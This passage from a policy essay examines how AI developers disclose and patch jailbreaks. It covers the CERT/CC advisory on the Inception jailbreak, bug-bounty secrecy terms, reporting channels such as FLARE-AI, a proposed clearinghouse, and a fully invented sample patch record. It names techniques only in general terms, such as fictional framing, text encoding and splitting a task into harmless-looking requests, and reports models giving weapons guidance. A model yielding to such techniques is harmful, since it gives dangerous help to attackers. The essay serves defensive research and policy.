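Automatic updates also remove the most familiar argument for publishing an advisory, because customers have nothing to install. But researchers still need to know which of their results came before the patch, businesses that build on the model need to know why its behaviour changed, and other developers need to know that the technique exists. Publishing an advisory for these reasons does not make the patched service itself safer in the short term, which may be why developers feel less pressure to do it.

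### Other vendors' models and downloaded copies

The argument for secrecy is stronger when a jailbreak works on several companies' models. A flaw in one document viewer often comes from a mistake in that program's code, so a rival viewer may be safe. Jailbreaks frequently carry over from one company's models to another's, so a developer that publishes a prompt after patching its own service could put other companies' services at risk.

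Suppose six services are vulnerable to the same jailbreak. Five patch it 3, 5, 10, 20 and 60 days after a researcher reports it, and the sixth never does. If the researcher publishes the prompt right after the first patch, the other five services are still exposed. Waiting for all six would mean never publishing. A 45-day limit would leave two services exposed, but it would give every company the same amount of time to patch.

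This works only if all six companies receive the report. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has arranged for members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to share such information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say members should use the arrangement heavily and publish figures on how much they use it. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether a jailbreak reported to one company reaches the rest.

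Disclosure is harder to handle for downloaded models, because anyone who has the old weights can keep using them after the developer releases a more robust version. An embargo on a software flaw gives users time to protect their own computers. But the user who keeps a vulnerable model may be the person who wants to misuse it, and a longer embargo would not stop them.

That is a good reason never to publish a prompt that gets dangerous help from such a model. But secrecy may offer only modest protection, because people who have a model's weights can also remove its safeguards by training it further, so a skilled attacker may not need a jailbreak. Secrecy does more to stop people who can paste a prompt but cannot retrain a model.

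### A jailbreak may have no clear fixed state

An advisory about a document viewer can list version 4.7 as fixed because the proof of concept no longer works on it. A patch for a jailbreak might only lower its success rate, say from 80% to 5%. The developer could reasonably call this a fix, but a persistent attacker would probably still get through.

For jailbreaks, "fixed" therefore needs a threshold, with a stated number of attempts and range of wordings. *X.js* shows that a listed fix can be wrong even in software, where one run of the test exploit is often enough to check it, unlike with a jailbreak.

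Version numbers are also less useful for models than for ordinary software, because the filters around a model can change while its name stays the same. A patched version may become vulnerable again if the developer relaxes a filter to reduce false alarms.

Patches may not carry over to the next model. Software engineers usually build a new version of a program from the corrected code, so the fix stays in unless somebody removes it. A new AI model is trained again, so the developer has to keep the old filter or repeat the relevant safety training. Franco's tests suggest that Claude Fable 5.1 resists persuasion less well than Fable 5, which is a reason to check whether fixes have carried over. A developer that marks a jailbreak as fixed would have to retest it on every later release to keep that label accurate.

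### The Inception jailbreak

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) tried to apply coordinated disclosure to jailbreaks in the spring of 2025. Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, published on 25 April, covers two techniques that worked on many companies' chatbots with almost identical wording. David Kuszmar had reported one, called Inception, which uses a fictional framing, and Jacob Liddle had reported the other, which approaches the forbidden request indirectly.

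Inception worked on eight services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral. The other technique worked on all but Meta AI. The CERT Coordination Center rated each technique as low in severity on its own but thought their reach across so many services increased the risk. It took that reach as evidence of a weakness common to popular AI systems.

The centre notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. The first five had 50 days' notice before publication, while Meta had 38 and X had 17. The list of notified vendors does not include Microsoft, although its Copilot is among the affected services.

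In the note's summary, the CERT Coordination Center wrote that various affected vendors had provided statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreak, but the individual vendor entries include a statement only from DeepSeek. The center listed the status of each of the other six companies as unknown and said it had received no statement from them. Some vendors may have responded informally, or the summary may be wrong.

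DeepSeek's entry lists the company as "not affected" by Inception, although the note also names its service among those on which the jailbreak works. DeepSeek had replied on 27 March that the model had made up the supposed internal parameters and system prompt in the example, so no real information had leaked. It classed the problem as a "traditional jailbreak attack", not a vulnerability in the system's architecture. "Not affected" therefore seems to mean that DeepSeek did not consider the jailbreak a security vulnerability, not that the jailbreak failed.

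The note gives outsiders an identifier, the names of the services and the dates CERT/CC contacted the vendors. It doesn't show which companies changed their services, when they changed them or which model versions they tested. Inception therefore had a public advisory, but any patches for it were still silent.

More than a year later, Kuszmar (2026) wrote about the work in *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side*, an essay for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum dated 14 July. The essay describes systemic vulnerabilities in nearly all major language models and calls for slower deployment, more transparency and large-scale safety research. Ghost's *Research, Analysis, and Opinions on AI and LLMs*, a directory of newsletter writers, credits Kuszmar with discovering three vulnerabilities besides Inception.

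The claim that Inception still works came later, in iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), an article published on a Greek technology site on 5 December 2026. It reported that the researcher behind the July account had found seven ways to jailbreak language models, two of which worked on Claude. The researcher said that Anthropic had marked those two "resolved" after being told of them. A few days before Anthropic's stock market flotation, the researcher tried Inception again and found that Claude was still vulnerable to the same prompts. iGuRu.gr also reported that Anthropic had not answered the researcher's reports. Anthropic does not appear to have responded publicly.

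The July essay cannot support this claim, because it came out months before the article that reported the new test. CERT/CC's note doesn't confirm the "resolved" label either, since its entry for Anthropic has no statement. The only evidence for the claim is the researcher's word, as reported by one news site. The article gives no success rate, number of attempts or version of Claude.

If the claim is accurate, the failure is more basic than a patch being too prompt-specific, because even a simple blocklist would stop unchanged prompts. Anthropic may never have patched Inception, or it may have patched a model it has since replaced. A patch could also have made the jailbreak less reliable without stopping it, in which case the researcher might have got through after a few attempts. Or "resolved" could mean only that an employee had closed the report.

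Whether Inception still works may also depend on what the prompt asks for, because Anthropic protects some subjects with dedicated classifiers. The researcher obtained dangerous answers from various models, ranging from instructions for a petrol bomb to advice on enriching uranium. With software, a sceptic could install the version listed as fixed and test it. Outsiders can't settle the dispute over Claude this way unless Anthropic reveals what it changed and on which model.

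### Confidentiality terms in bug bounties

Many jailbreaks never get an advisory because the people who find them have agreed not to disclose them. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, the organisation behind the leaderboard tests. Both have reported jailbreaks to developers and would benefit from better reporting channels. They know of only two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, that offer a concrete way to report a jailbreak.

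For jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Anthropic and OpenAI use bug bounties, which pay people for finding flaws. A researcher must apply, be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The company then grades the submission by criteria that the researcher can't see. Anthropic's terms forbid participants from revealing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without its consent. OpenAI's terms cover "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

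Such nondisclosure terms can keep a narrow patch hidden. The person who found the jailbreak is often the only outsider who measured its success rate, and perhaps that of some variants, before the patch. If the variants still work afterwards, the NDA prevents that person from publishing the comparison. The terms also leave unclear whether someone may report a jailbreak to more than one company if it works on several companies' models.

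The companies have a reason to insist on some secrecy. A weapons bounty pays people to write prompts that get dangerous information from a model, and publishing such a prompt before the model is patched could cause serious harm. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this but object that the agreements have no end date and cover far more than the dangerous material. They propose that an NDA should keep full prompts and harmful answers secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. It should also let them notify governments and other affected developers.

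Software bounties have moved in the same direction. Katie Moussouris, the security specialist who questioned the severity of the Fable 5 jailbreak, built Microsoft's first bounty programme. She asks why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially when payment is not guaranteed. Some researchers may already be staying away. When OpenAI announced a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, most of the reaction on the technology forum Hacker News was critical, and one user interested in the subject thought signing an NDA was "a lot to ask". But forum comments can't show how many skilled people declined.

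Researchers who refuse to sign may publish their jailbreaks on social media, where anyone can copy them before a patch exists. Anthropic itself has written that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher might prefer to sell a jailbreak on the black market. Strict secrecy could therefore make some jailbreaks more likely to spread.

Anthropic's programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 has much more open terms than those for biology reports. Anyone can submit a report without signing an NDA, tell other affected vendors about the jailbreak, and publish the findings after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. The programme pays nothing and does not cover other subjects, such as weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave see no difference in the severity of the risks that would explain the stricter terms for biology, so they attribute the programme's openness to pressure on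 Anthropic after the US government restricted Fable 5.

That explanation is plausible, but the risks may also differ in how long they last. A jailbreak that helps someone find a software flaw becomes less useful once the flaw has a fix, while instructions for making a biological weapon stay dangerous after the developer patches the jailbreak that produced them. This would justify keeping the answers secret for longer, but not a ban on revealing that a patch exists.

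| Channel | Who can report | Rules on publication | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic weapons bounties | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | No disclosure without the company's consent | Secrecy continues after the patch |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity programme | Anyone | Allowed after agreeing on the timing | Covers only one subject and pays nothing |
| Google's reporting buttons | Anyone using the product | No process for publication | No way to describe a technique |
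| SpaceXAI's safety address | Anyone | No process for publication | No assurance of a reply |

### Vendors that exclude jailbreaks

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, leave jailbreaks out of their vulnerability programmes, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. These programmes deal with conventional security problems, such as stolen company data or access to other people's accounts. However, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *FLARE-AI* that Google's programme accepts three of the four types of prompt attack it defines, while reports about forbidden content go elsewhere.

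Google's stated reason is that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it prefers the reporting tools built into its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but receives no acknowledgement and cannot track the report. Another form accepts complaints that an answer is illegal in the user's country, but Google warns that submitting it does not guarantee action. Neither tool lets a researcher explain how a jailbreak works across many requests.

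Barton-Cooper and Gleave also dispute that fixes take so long, since some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Peng and colleagues' experiments support this for variants of a known technique. Google has a stronger case if it means the underlying weakness, which nobody knows how to remove. But that would explain only why a complete fix is slow, not why the company has no suitable place to send a report. An early warning could help it block the technique while it works on the larger problem.

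Cost may be a better reason to exclude jailbreaks from a paid programme. A company that paid for every jailbreak could receive thousands of reports of the same weakness in different words, many describing jailbreaks that produce nothing dangerous. It could reduce this problem by paying only for serious, universal jailbreaks and accepting other reports without payment.

SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, attaching screenshots and redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated response. This one case can't show how the company treats reports in general, or whether it patched the jailbreak without replying. If it did, Barton-Cooper would have had to test the model again to find out.

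Developers may also leave reports unanswered because they fear lawsuits. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a developer's own records of its models' risks could help people who sue it for negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this gives companies an incentive not to acknowledge reports. As evidence that developers worry about liability, they note that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill to limit liability for mass harm from frontier AI, then withdrew its support after public criticism. This shows an interest in liability, but it does not show that any company ignored a jailbreak report for legal reasons.

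### FLARE-AI

Even a researcher who wants to follow the rules may not know where to send a jailbreak that affects several companies. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting flaws and incidents, run by AI developers, security organisations and public databases. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know about existing channels, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

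The 12 reporting systems differ widely. Three allow anonymous reports, nine allow public disclosure and eight coordinate with other organisations. OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd, a bounty platform, has 7 fields, and the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has 53. Short forms are easier for reporters, but developers told the researchers that they need to know the model, its version and how the user accessed it, such as through the website or an API. Most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box. This also makes it harder to repeat the test after a patch.

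FLARE-AI is an open-source form meant to solve these problems. Reporters answer a few questions to classify the flaw and then see only the fields that apply. There are 17 to 30 fields depending on the case, and six are required. The form produces a report in a standard format that other organisations' software can read. Reporters can download the report without the system storing it, or send it to several developers, coordinators and databases at once. The form gives separate guidance for material that may be illegal even to possess, such as images of child abuse. Only one of the other 12 systems does this.

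Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and CERT/CC took part in developing FLARE-AI, which can send a report straight into CERT/CC's coordination process. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome it as a first step but note that it relies on developers choosing to engage. In the Inception case, a standard report could have recorded each model's version, but it would not have made the companies answer CERT/CC or state what they had changed. FLARE-AI passes on reports of flaws but has no separate system for publishing what happened to them.

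### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse to handle the later steps. It would accept reports year-round, verify who submitted them, and apply NDAs with the limits described above. It would also work with outside specialists to assess each jailbreak by a common severity standard, so developers would no longer grade reports about their own models.

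The clearinghouse would then notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. It could also hold shared collections of jailbreaks that developers use to train their classifiers. When the embargo ended, it would pay the finder a bounty from a developer-supported fund, help publish the work, and release figures on how common and severe jailbreaks are and how long each developer takes to fix them.

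This would address several weaknesses in the Inception case. A developer that did not reply would still face a deadline, and a jailbreak would reach all the companies on the same day instead of over more than a month. But the reliability of the repair times would depend on how the clearinghouse defined a fix. If the clearinghouse retested only the reported prompt, a developer could get an excellent repair time by adding that prompt to a blocklist.

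The clearinghouse could run a better test, although the proposal does not include one. It would receive the jailbreak before the developer did, so it could test private variants before and after the patch and calculate the generalization gap. Testing would have to be quick for severe jailbreaks, since each day would delay the warning to developers.

Developers would have to give up some control, and a clearinghouse holding working jailbreaks for many models would be an attractive target for thieves. Funding is also difficult, because the companies whose models it assessed would pay for the bounties. CERT/CC is a partial precedent. It has coordinated software vendors for decades, but in the Inception case it could not get a statement from six of the seven companies it listed.

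In June, Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that the US government was setting up its own clearinghouse for vulnerability reports under an executive order on AI security, and that it would probably sort jailbreak reports by urgency. A government body could put more pressure on developers than a voluntary one, but developers might be wary of it because the restrictions on Fable 5 began after officials heard about a single jailbreak. Axios also noted doubts about how much cybersecurity talent the administration still had.

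### Publishing a patch without the prompt

The best argument for withholding details is that a finished jailbreak is easy to copy. The people who would benefit most from a published prompt are those who could not have written one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and attacks. Publishing a prompt could help such a group even after the original developer has patched it, if it still works on another company's service or on a downloaded model.

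Developers also have reasons to keep the design of a patch secret. An attacker who knows which phrases or features trigger a classifier can avoid them. Even an announcement without these details might attract people to a technique they had not considered.

These are good reasons to keep the prompt, the harmful answers and the classifier's rules confidential, but much weaker reasons to keep the patch itself secret. A developer can announce that it changed its safeguards on a certain date, name the general type of jailbreak and say how widely the patch works, without giving anyone a prompt to copy. Anthropic did part of this for Fable 5, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6, without having to publish the prompt.

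Attackers who already use the jailbreak will learn of the patch even if no one announces it, because their prompt will stop working. Researchers and customers who never had the prompt can't notice this, so keeping the patch's existence secret hides more from them than from the attackers.

Publishing how much a patch covers carries more risk than publishing its date. If a developer reports that complete rewrites of a jailbreak still succeed half the time, attackers learn that rewriting is worth the effort. Some would find this out quickly without help, as Shen and colleagues did with old prompts on ChatGPT, but others might have given up after the first refusal.

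An embargo can also handle this case. The developer could announce the patch immediately, share the results for variants confidentially with a coordinator, and publish them when it has a broader patch or when a fixed period ends. The deadline would matter most if the developer never broadened the patch, because it would then have the strongest reason to keep the results secret.

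## What developers report about patches, and what they should report

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card describing the model's abilities, risks and safeguards. These cards can be detailed. According to SC Media, Anthropic reported at Claude Fable 5's launch that a public bug bounty with about 100,000 attempts had produced no universal jailbreaks and two that worked only on particular tasks. Later changes are harder to follow, because a developer may announce them in a blog post, a changelog or the next model's card, or not at all.

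### Changes to Fable 5 after its release

The fullest public accounts of such changes come from Anthropic, and most of them concern Fable 5. The earliest change came two days after launch and did not concern jailbreaks. Anthropic had designed Fable 5 to give weaker help with some work on developing frontier AI models. In the original description, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic wrote that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". They would make Fable 5 itself less effective, for example by modifying the prompt, rather than pass the request to another model. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

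The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 covers the replacement in its entry for 11 June. The new safeguard sends such requests to an Opus model, as Fable 5's other safeguards do, and Anthropic lists the sections of the card that it rewrote as a result. A tester could easily have mistaken the original safeguard for a patch, because the service would still have answered, but less well. The changelog shows that a developer can add a dated entry about a safeguard to a published card.

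Anthropic's next three accounts of its safeguards differ in what they include.

| Change | Date | Target | Tests of variants | False alarms | Retesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5's new cybersecurity classifier | 1 July | The technique in the Amazon report | None reported | More in routine coding, no figure | CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, no figures |
| Fable 5's new biology classifier | 7 August | Harmless requests that the old classifier blocked | None reported | About 85% fewer biology requests diverted | Anthropic checked that harmful requests still "generally" trigger it, no figure |
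| Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards | 1 September | Misuse in general, no individual patch | New attacks, none tied to an earlier jailbreak | Fewer than Fable 5 had at launch | Anthropic reran a test on four models, and three outside firms attacked Fable 5.1 |

In July, Anthropic gave a figure for the technique it had blocked but none for false alarms. In August, it did the reverse. Readers need both figures for the same change.

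Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 is a better example of how to retest. In one test, an AI attacker can call the protected model up to 400 times and return to an earlier point in the conversation when a filter blocks it. Since its previous report, Anthropic had removed two tasks from this test, added seven and upgraded one of the graders. It listed these changes, reran the updated test on Fable 5 and three other models, and found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5. Without the reruns, readers might have compared Fable 5.1's result with the 5.4% success rate that SC Media reported for Fable 5 at launch, which came from an earlier set of tasks.

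The card also shows that the number of jailbreaks a developer reports depends on how it defines one. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and reported 11 possible jailbreaks. Anthropic concluded that the model had stayed within its rules in all 11. In one, the model had found and repaired a flaw, which Anthropic allows. In the other ten, the testers had split the job into requests that each looked defensive or educational. Four of those ten sessions ended in a working exploit, but only with help from a weaker model. Anthropic's reasoning is plausible, and the company gave enough detail for readers to dispute it. Anthropic did not report changing anything in response.

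Anthropic also changed its rules between the two models. Fable 5.1 may look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user, which Fable 5 often refused to do. If the Amazon researchers' technique works again on Fable 5.1, that could mean that the July patch has lapsed, or only that Anthropic now permits much of what the technique produced. In the card's cybersecurity chapter, Anthropic says it finds and patches jailbreaks but lists no individual patches, so readers cannot tell what happened to this one.

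### Other developers and private notice

In its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI gave a before-and-after figure for only one attack. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes, so a researcher whose jailbreak stops working on one of their models has no case file to check for an explanation.

Developers sometimes notify governments instead of the public. When it restored Fable 5, Anthropic promised to tell US officials about significant jailbreaks and share the safeguards it builds in response, so that officials can test them independently. It also said it would immediately begin deploying preliminary fixes for the most severe jailbreaks. If Anthropic keeps these promises, officials will learn much of what belongs in a public notice, but researchers who rerun published prompts won't have that information.

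Outside assessors who work inside the companies can publish more. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups may publish independently on the subjects agreed with OpenAI, which can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. An assessor with these rights could publish how well a patch stops variants of a jailbreak, if patches are within its remit and it hears about each one early enough to test the unpatched system.

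### What the law requires

Lawmakers have mostly required reports of incidents, and a jailbreak found in testing usually isn't one. Longpre and colleagues define an incident as "a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss, or policy violations", and a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that makes such a violation possible. A new jailbreak is a flaw from the start but becomes an incident only when someone uses it.

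California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. These include "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", deaths or injuries that follow from stolen model weights or loss of control over a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A jailbreak that nobody has used to cause harm on this scale does not fit any of these categories, and neither does its patch.

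SB 53 also requires a public report when a developer releases a new frontier model or substantially modifies an old one. Retraining a classifier around an unchanged model probably would not count as a substantial modification. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. This could apply to a company that claims to have stopped a dangerous jailbreak technique when it has blocked only one prompt, but a company that makes no claim about the patch faces less legal risk.

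New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents to 72 hours. The bill that legislators passed in 2025 would also have covered "the critical failure of any technical or administrative controls" if the failure showed an increased risk of critical harm. A severe universal jailbreak might have qualified. Legislators later brought the law closer to California's. Illinois's SB 315 is similar and adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. Auditors could ask to see how a developer tests its patches, but this would not give the public a dated notice of each patch.

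The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" harm such as a death or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act, agree to report such incidents to the authorities. The code comes closer to covering patches in its rules on model reports, which signatories send to the European Commission's AI Office. They must update a report if they have reason to believe that the case for a model's safety has been "materially undermined". A severe jailbreak could require such an update, which would presumably describe the fix, but the public would see a summary at most.

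Anthropic says its compliance framework is meant to satisfy, among other rules, the California law and the EU code. A developer can follow both without publishing a notice that it has patched a jailbreak.

### The leaderboard's minimal standard

A private standard could require more than the law does. Timm and colleagues, the researchers behind FAR.AI's leaderboard, proposed one in July 2026, the FAR.AI Minimal Standard for Safeguards. It requires only that a model have the defences that several companies already use against attacks that anyone can easily find. It covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. A model falls short if known or readily discoverable versions of the listed jailbreaks can reliably get working instructions from it.

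The standard covers results and leaves the methods to the developer. This makes the standard harder to satisfy with a blocklist, because testers can draw new combinations from more than 100 million. FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted version of its first report before publication, so they may have patched the combinations in it since then. Testers can easily renew the random part of the test, but the 500 expert combinations are harder to replace because they depend on one tester's experience.

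However, the standard does not require developers to report patches. Suppose the next round finds 2 universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations for a Google model, compared with 18 in July. Google might have trained a better model, added a filter or blocked some of the building blocks that FAR.AI uses. A dated list of patches would help readers choose between these explanations.

### A patch record, field by field

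A developer could close most of these gaps by publishing a short record of each patch in a standard format.

The record should begin with the date the patch reached users, so researchers can tell which results came before it. If the patch reached different platforms on different days, the record should give each date. It should also list the affected versions and how users reach them, such as through the website or an API. Outsiders need these details to check the fix.

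Developers should report which layer they changed, such as the model or the system prompt, because the layer determines whom the patch protects. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on plainly harmful requests without its extra production filters. Through the API, with no system prompt, 5.3% of its answers were harmful, up from 3.1% for Fable 5. On Claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, both models gave harmful answers about 0.5% of the time. The instructions made up for the weaker model on the website, but they cannot protect a company that uses the API without them. Outsiders can check the system prompt more easily than most layers because Anthropic publishes its system prompts.

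If developers report the class of jailbreak technique a patch targets, researchers can identify which old results it may have affected. A general label such as "fictional framing" or "text encoding" is enough, along with the subject of the requests. The record should also include the version of the developer's rules that applied, so that later readers can tell a failed patch from a decision to allow more.

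The number of disclosed prompts used to build the patch shows how much the developer had to learn from. Whether the developer generated variations of those prompts also matters, because those variations can no longer serve as held-out tests. A patch that stops most new variants after training on one prompt is more impressive than one that needed thousands.

The most important figures to report are the success rates before and after the patch, on both the disclosed prompts and held-out variants. These four rates are needed to calculate the generalization gap. The developer should publish them along with the gap, because a patch that fails on everything has a gap of zero.

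Readers can't interpret those rates without the number of attempts and the judge's error rates. One overall error rate may not be enough, since the judge that Timm and colleagues used missed 33% of real jailbreaks in biology but only 11.4% in cybersecurity. If false positives are negligible, a measured success rate of 5% would mean a true rate of about 7.5% in biology and 5.6% in cybersecurity. Readers also need the test settings. The same researchers note that models are generally harder to jailbreak when they reason for longer, so a developer could make a patch look better by running the second test at a higher reasoning level.

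The change in false alarms shows how much the patch hinders legitimate users. The developer should measure it on ordinary traffic and on harmless requests that resemble the jailbreak, because a patch can have little effect on the average user and still block most people in one profession.

Finally, developers should record who retested the patch and the date of the next retest. An outside tester has less reason to choose easy variants. Retests matter because models change quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 less than three months after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A developer that retested at each release would have retested a patch from early July twice by December. Timm and colleagues recommend turning each jailbreak found in testing into a reusable template for later evaluations, which would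 reduce the work of retesting.

### An invented record

Everything in the following record is invented, including the developer, its model and all the figures.

| Field | Entry | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 12 March on the developer's own services, 19 March on a partner's cloud platform | Public |
| Affected versions | Model X 3.0 and 3.1, on the website and API | Public |
| Layer changed | Input classifier retrained, model and system prompt unchanged | Public |
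| Class of technique | Fictional framing combined with a text encoding, used for cyberattack requests, under the February rules | Public |
| Disclosed prompts used | 12, plus 2,000 generated variations | Public |
| Success on disclosed prompts | 468 of 600 attempts (78%) before, 6 of 600 (1%) after | Public |
| Success on held-out variants | 432 of 600 attempts (72%) before, 132 of 600 (22%) after | Assessors now, public by 12 June |
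| Attempts | Each disclosed prompt once on each of 50 requests, each of 60 variants once on each of 10 requests, same settings throughout | Public |
| Judge | AI model that missed 30 of 200 real successes and wrongly counted 1 of 200 failures | Error rates public, instructions for assessors |
| False alarms | 30 of 10,000 ordinary harmless requests (0.30%) before, 42 (0.42%) after, and 9 of 300 harmless requests in encoded text (3%) before, 60 (20%) after | Public |
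| Retested by | An outside laboratory, which wrote the variants and ran both rounds | Public |
| Next retest | 12 June or the next model release, whichever comes first | Public |

The success rate fell by 77 percentage points on the disclosed prompts and 50 on the variants, so the generalization gap is 27 points. The patch clearly covers more than the original wording, but more than a fifth of attempts with new variants still succeed, or about 25% after correcting for the judge's errors. "Partly mitigated" would therefore be a fair public label, but it would be misleading to call the technique fixed.

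The record also shows that false alarms on ordinary requests barely rose, but the classifier now blocks a fifth of harmless requests in encoded text. The average doesn't show this, and a programmer who works with such text might want to know it before choosing the model.

An assessor who saw the individual results could learn more. If 19 of the 60 variants accounted for all 132 successes, the classifier would probably be missing a particular form of the technique, and the developer could train it on new examples of that form. The laboratory would have to write new variants for the next retest, because the developer would have seen the current ones.

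### What to publish and what to withhold

FAR.AI's report is a useful precedent for dividing information between a public version and a restricted one. Timm and colleagues published their results and methods but removed details that might help people misuse the jailbreaks. Government bodies, AI safety institutes, frontier developers and established security researchers can request the full version, but must give their name, organisation and intended use.

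Most of the record for a patch can be public from the first day. Trusted assessors should also get the disclosed prompts, the variants, the judge's instructions and the result of each attempt, because they need these to check the public figures. If the developer embargoes the results for variants, the record should include the date the embargo ends.

Developers should normally keep the classifier's exact rules and thresholds internal, since an assessor can usually measure a patch's effect without them. They should also keep users' conversations private and withhold the name of a researcher who reported the jailbreak and wants to remain anonymous. Assessors need to see harmful answers only to check the judge that grades them, and when the answers concern weapons, a redacted sample is often enough.

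### Objections to patch records

Patch records could help attackers, but the developer can embargo the part most useful to them, the results for variants. Anthropic's practice suggests that developers can describe techniques in general terms without much danger. Its Fable 5.1 card described how testers had split a task into harmless-looking requests and had a weaker model assemble the exploit, which is more detail than a patch record would need.

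Some risk remains, because a list of recent patches would show attackers which classes of technique had worked lately. For a rare and very dangerous technique, a developer could publish the patch's date and layer immediately and keep the class confidential until a trusted assessor agrees to its release. The developer alone should not be able to keep the class secret indefinitely.

A second objection is the amount of work, particularly for small developers. The invented record needed 2,400 jailbreak attempts, fewer than half of the 6,500 requests that Trajectory Labs sent to Fable 5.1. Running the attempts is probably less of a burden than the staff time needed to write variants and check the judge, and the delay while somebody tests the old system. If a dangerous jailbreak is already spreading, the developer should patch it immediately and keep a private copy of the old system for the "before"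 test.

A full record for every filter adjustment would be excessive, since some companies may retrain classifiers every few days. Developers could group minor changes into a monthly entry and write full records only for jailbreaks that are severe or already public. Severity alone is a poor criterion because a harmless but well-known prompt can distort a benchmark if many researchers reuse it.

Small companies could begin by reporting the date, versions, layer and class of technique, none of which requires a new test. A company that builds a product on another developer's model could pass on that developer's record and add entries only for its own filters.

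Developers could also manipulate the record. They might choose variants that resemble the disclosed prompts, describe the target so narrowly that every variant seems to be a different technique, or call a patch "routine retraining" to avoid reporting it. Outside testers can solve the first problem by writing the variants themselves. Solving the other two requires someone who can compare the public records with the company's internal log of changes. METR's staff at Anthropic or an auditor in Illinois might be able to do this if they have access to the log.

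Disputes over what counts as a jailbreak can also leave patches unreported. Soon after Fable 5's launch, an AI hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. A company may be right to reject such a claim and still adjust a filter in response. It should record the adjustment and note that it disputes the claim, because the change affects later tests just as much whether or not the jailbreak was real.

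The hardest objection to answer is that patch records would penalise candid developers. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed in its risk report that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported the lapse and noted that Anthropic had also downgraded its February verdict. The coverage was fair, since the lapse was serious and had lasted 11 months. But a rival with the same problem and no public report would have avoided the headline. Patch records could likewise make the developer that finds and fixes the most jailbreaks appear to have the weakest model.

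Patch counts would be easier to interpret if developers also published how much testing was done. Ten patches after 100,000 attempts don't mean the same thing as ten after 500, and a developer with no patches may have no way to receive reports. But developers would still have an incentive to stay silent as long as records are voluntary. If every large developer had to publish its records on the same schedule, a company could no longer avoid bad headlines by withholding its own. Legislators could add this requirement to the existing reporting rules in California, New York and Illinois, with shorter records for small companies.
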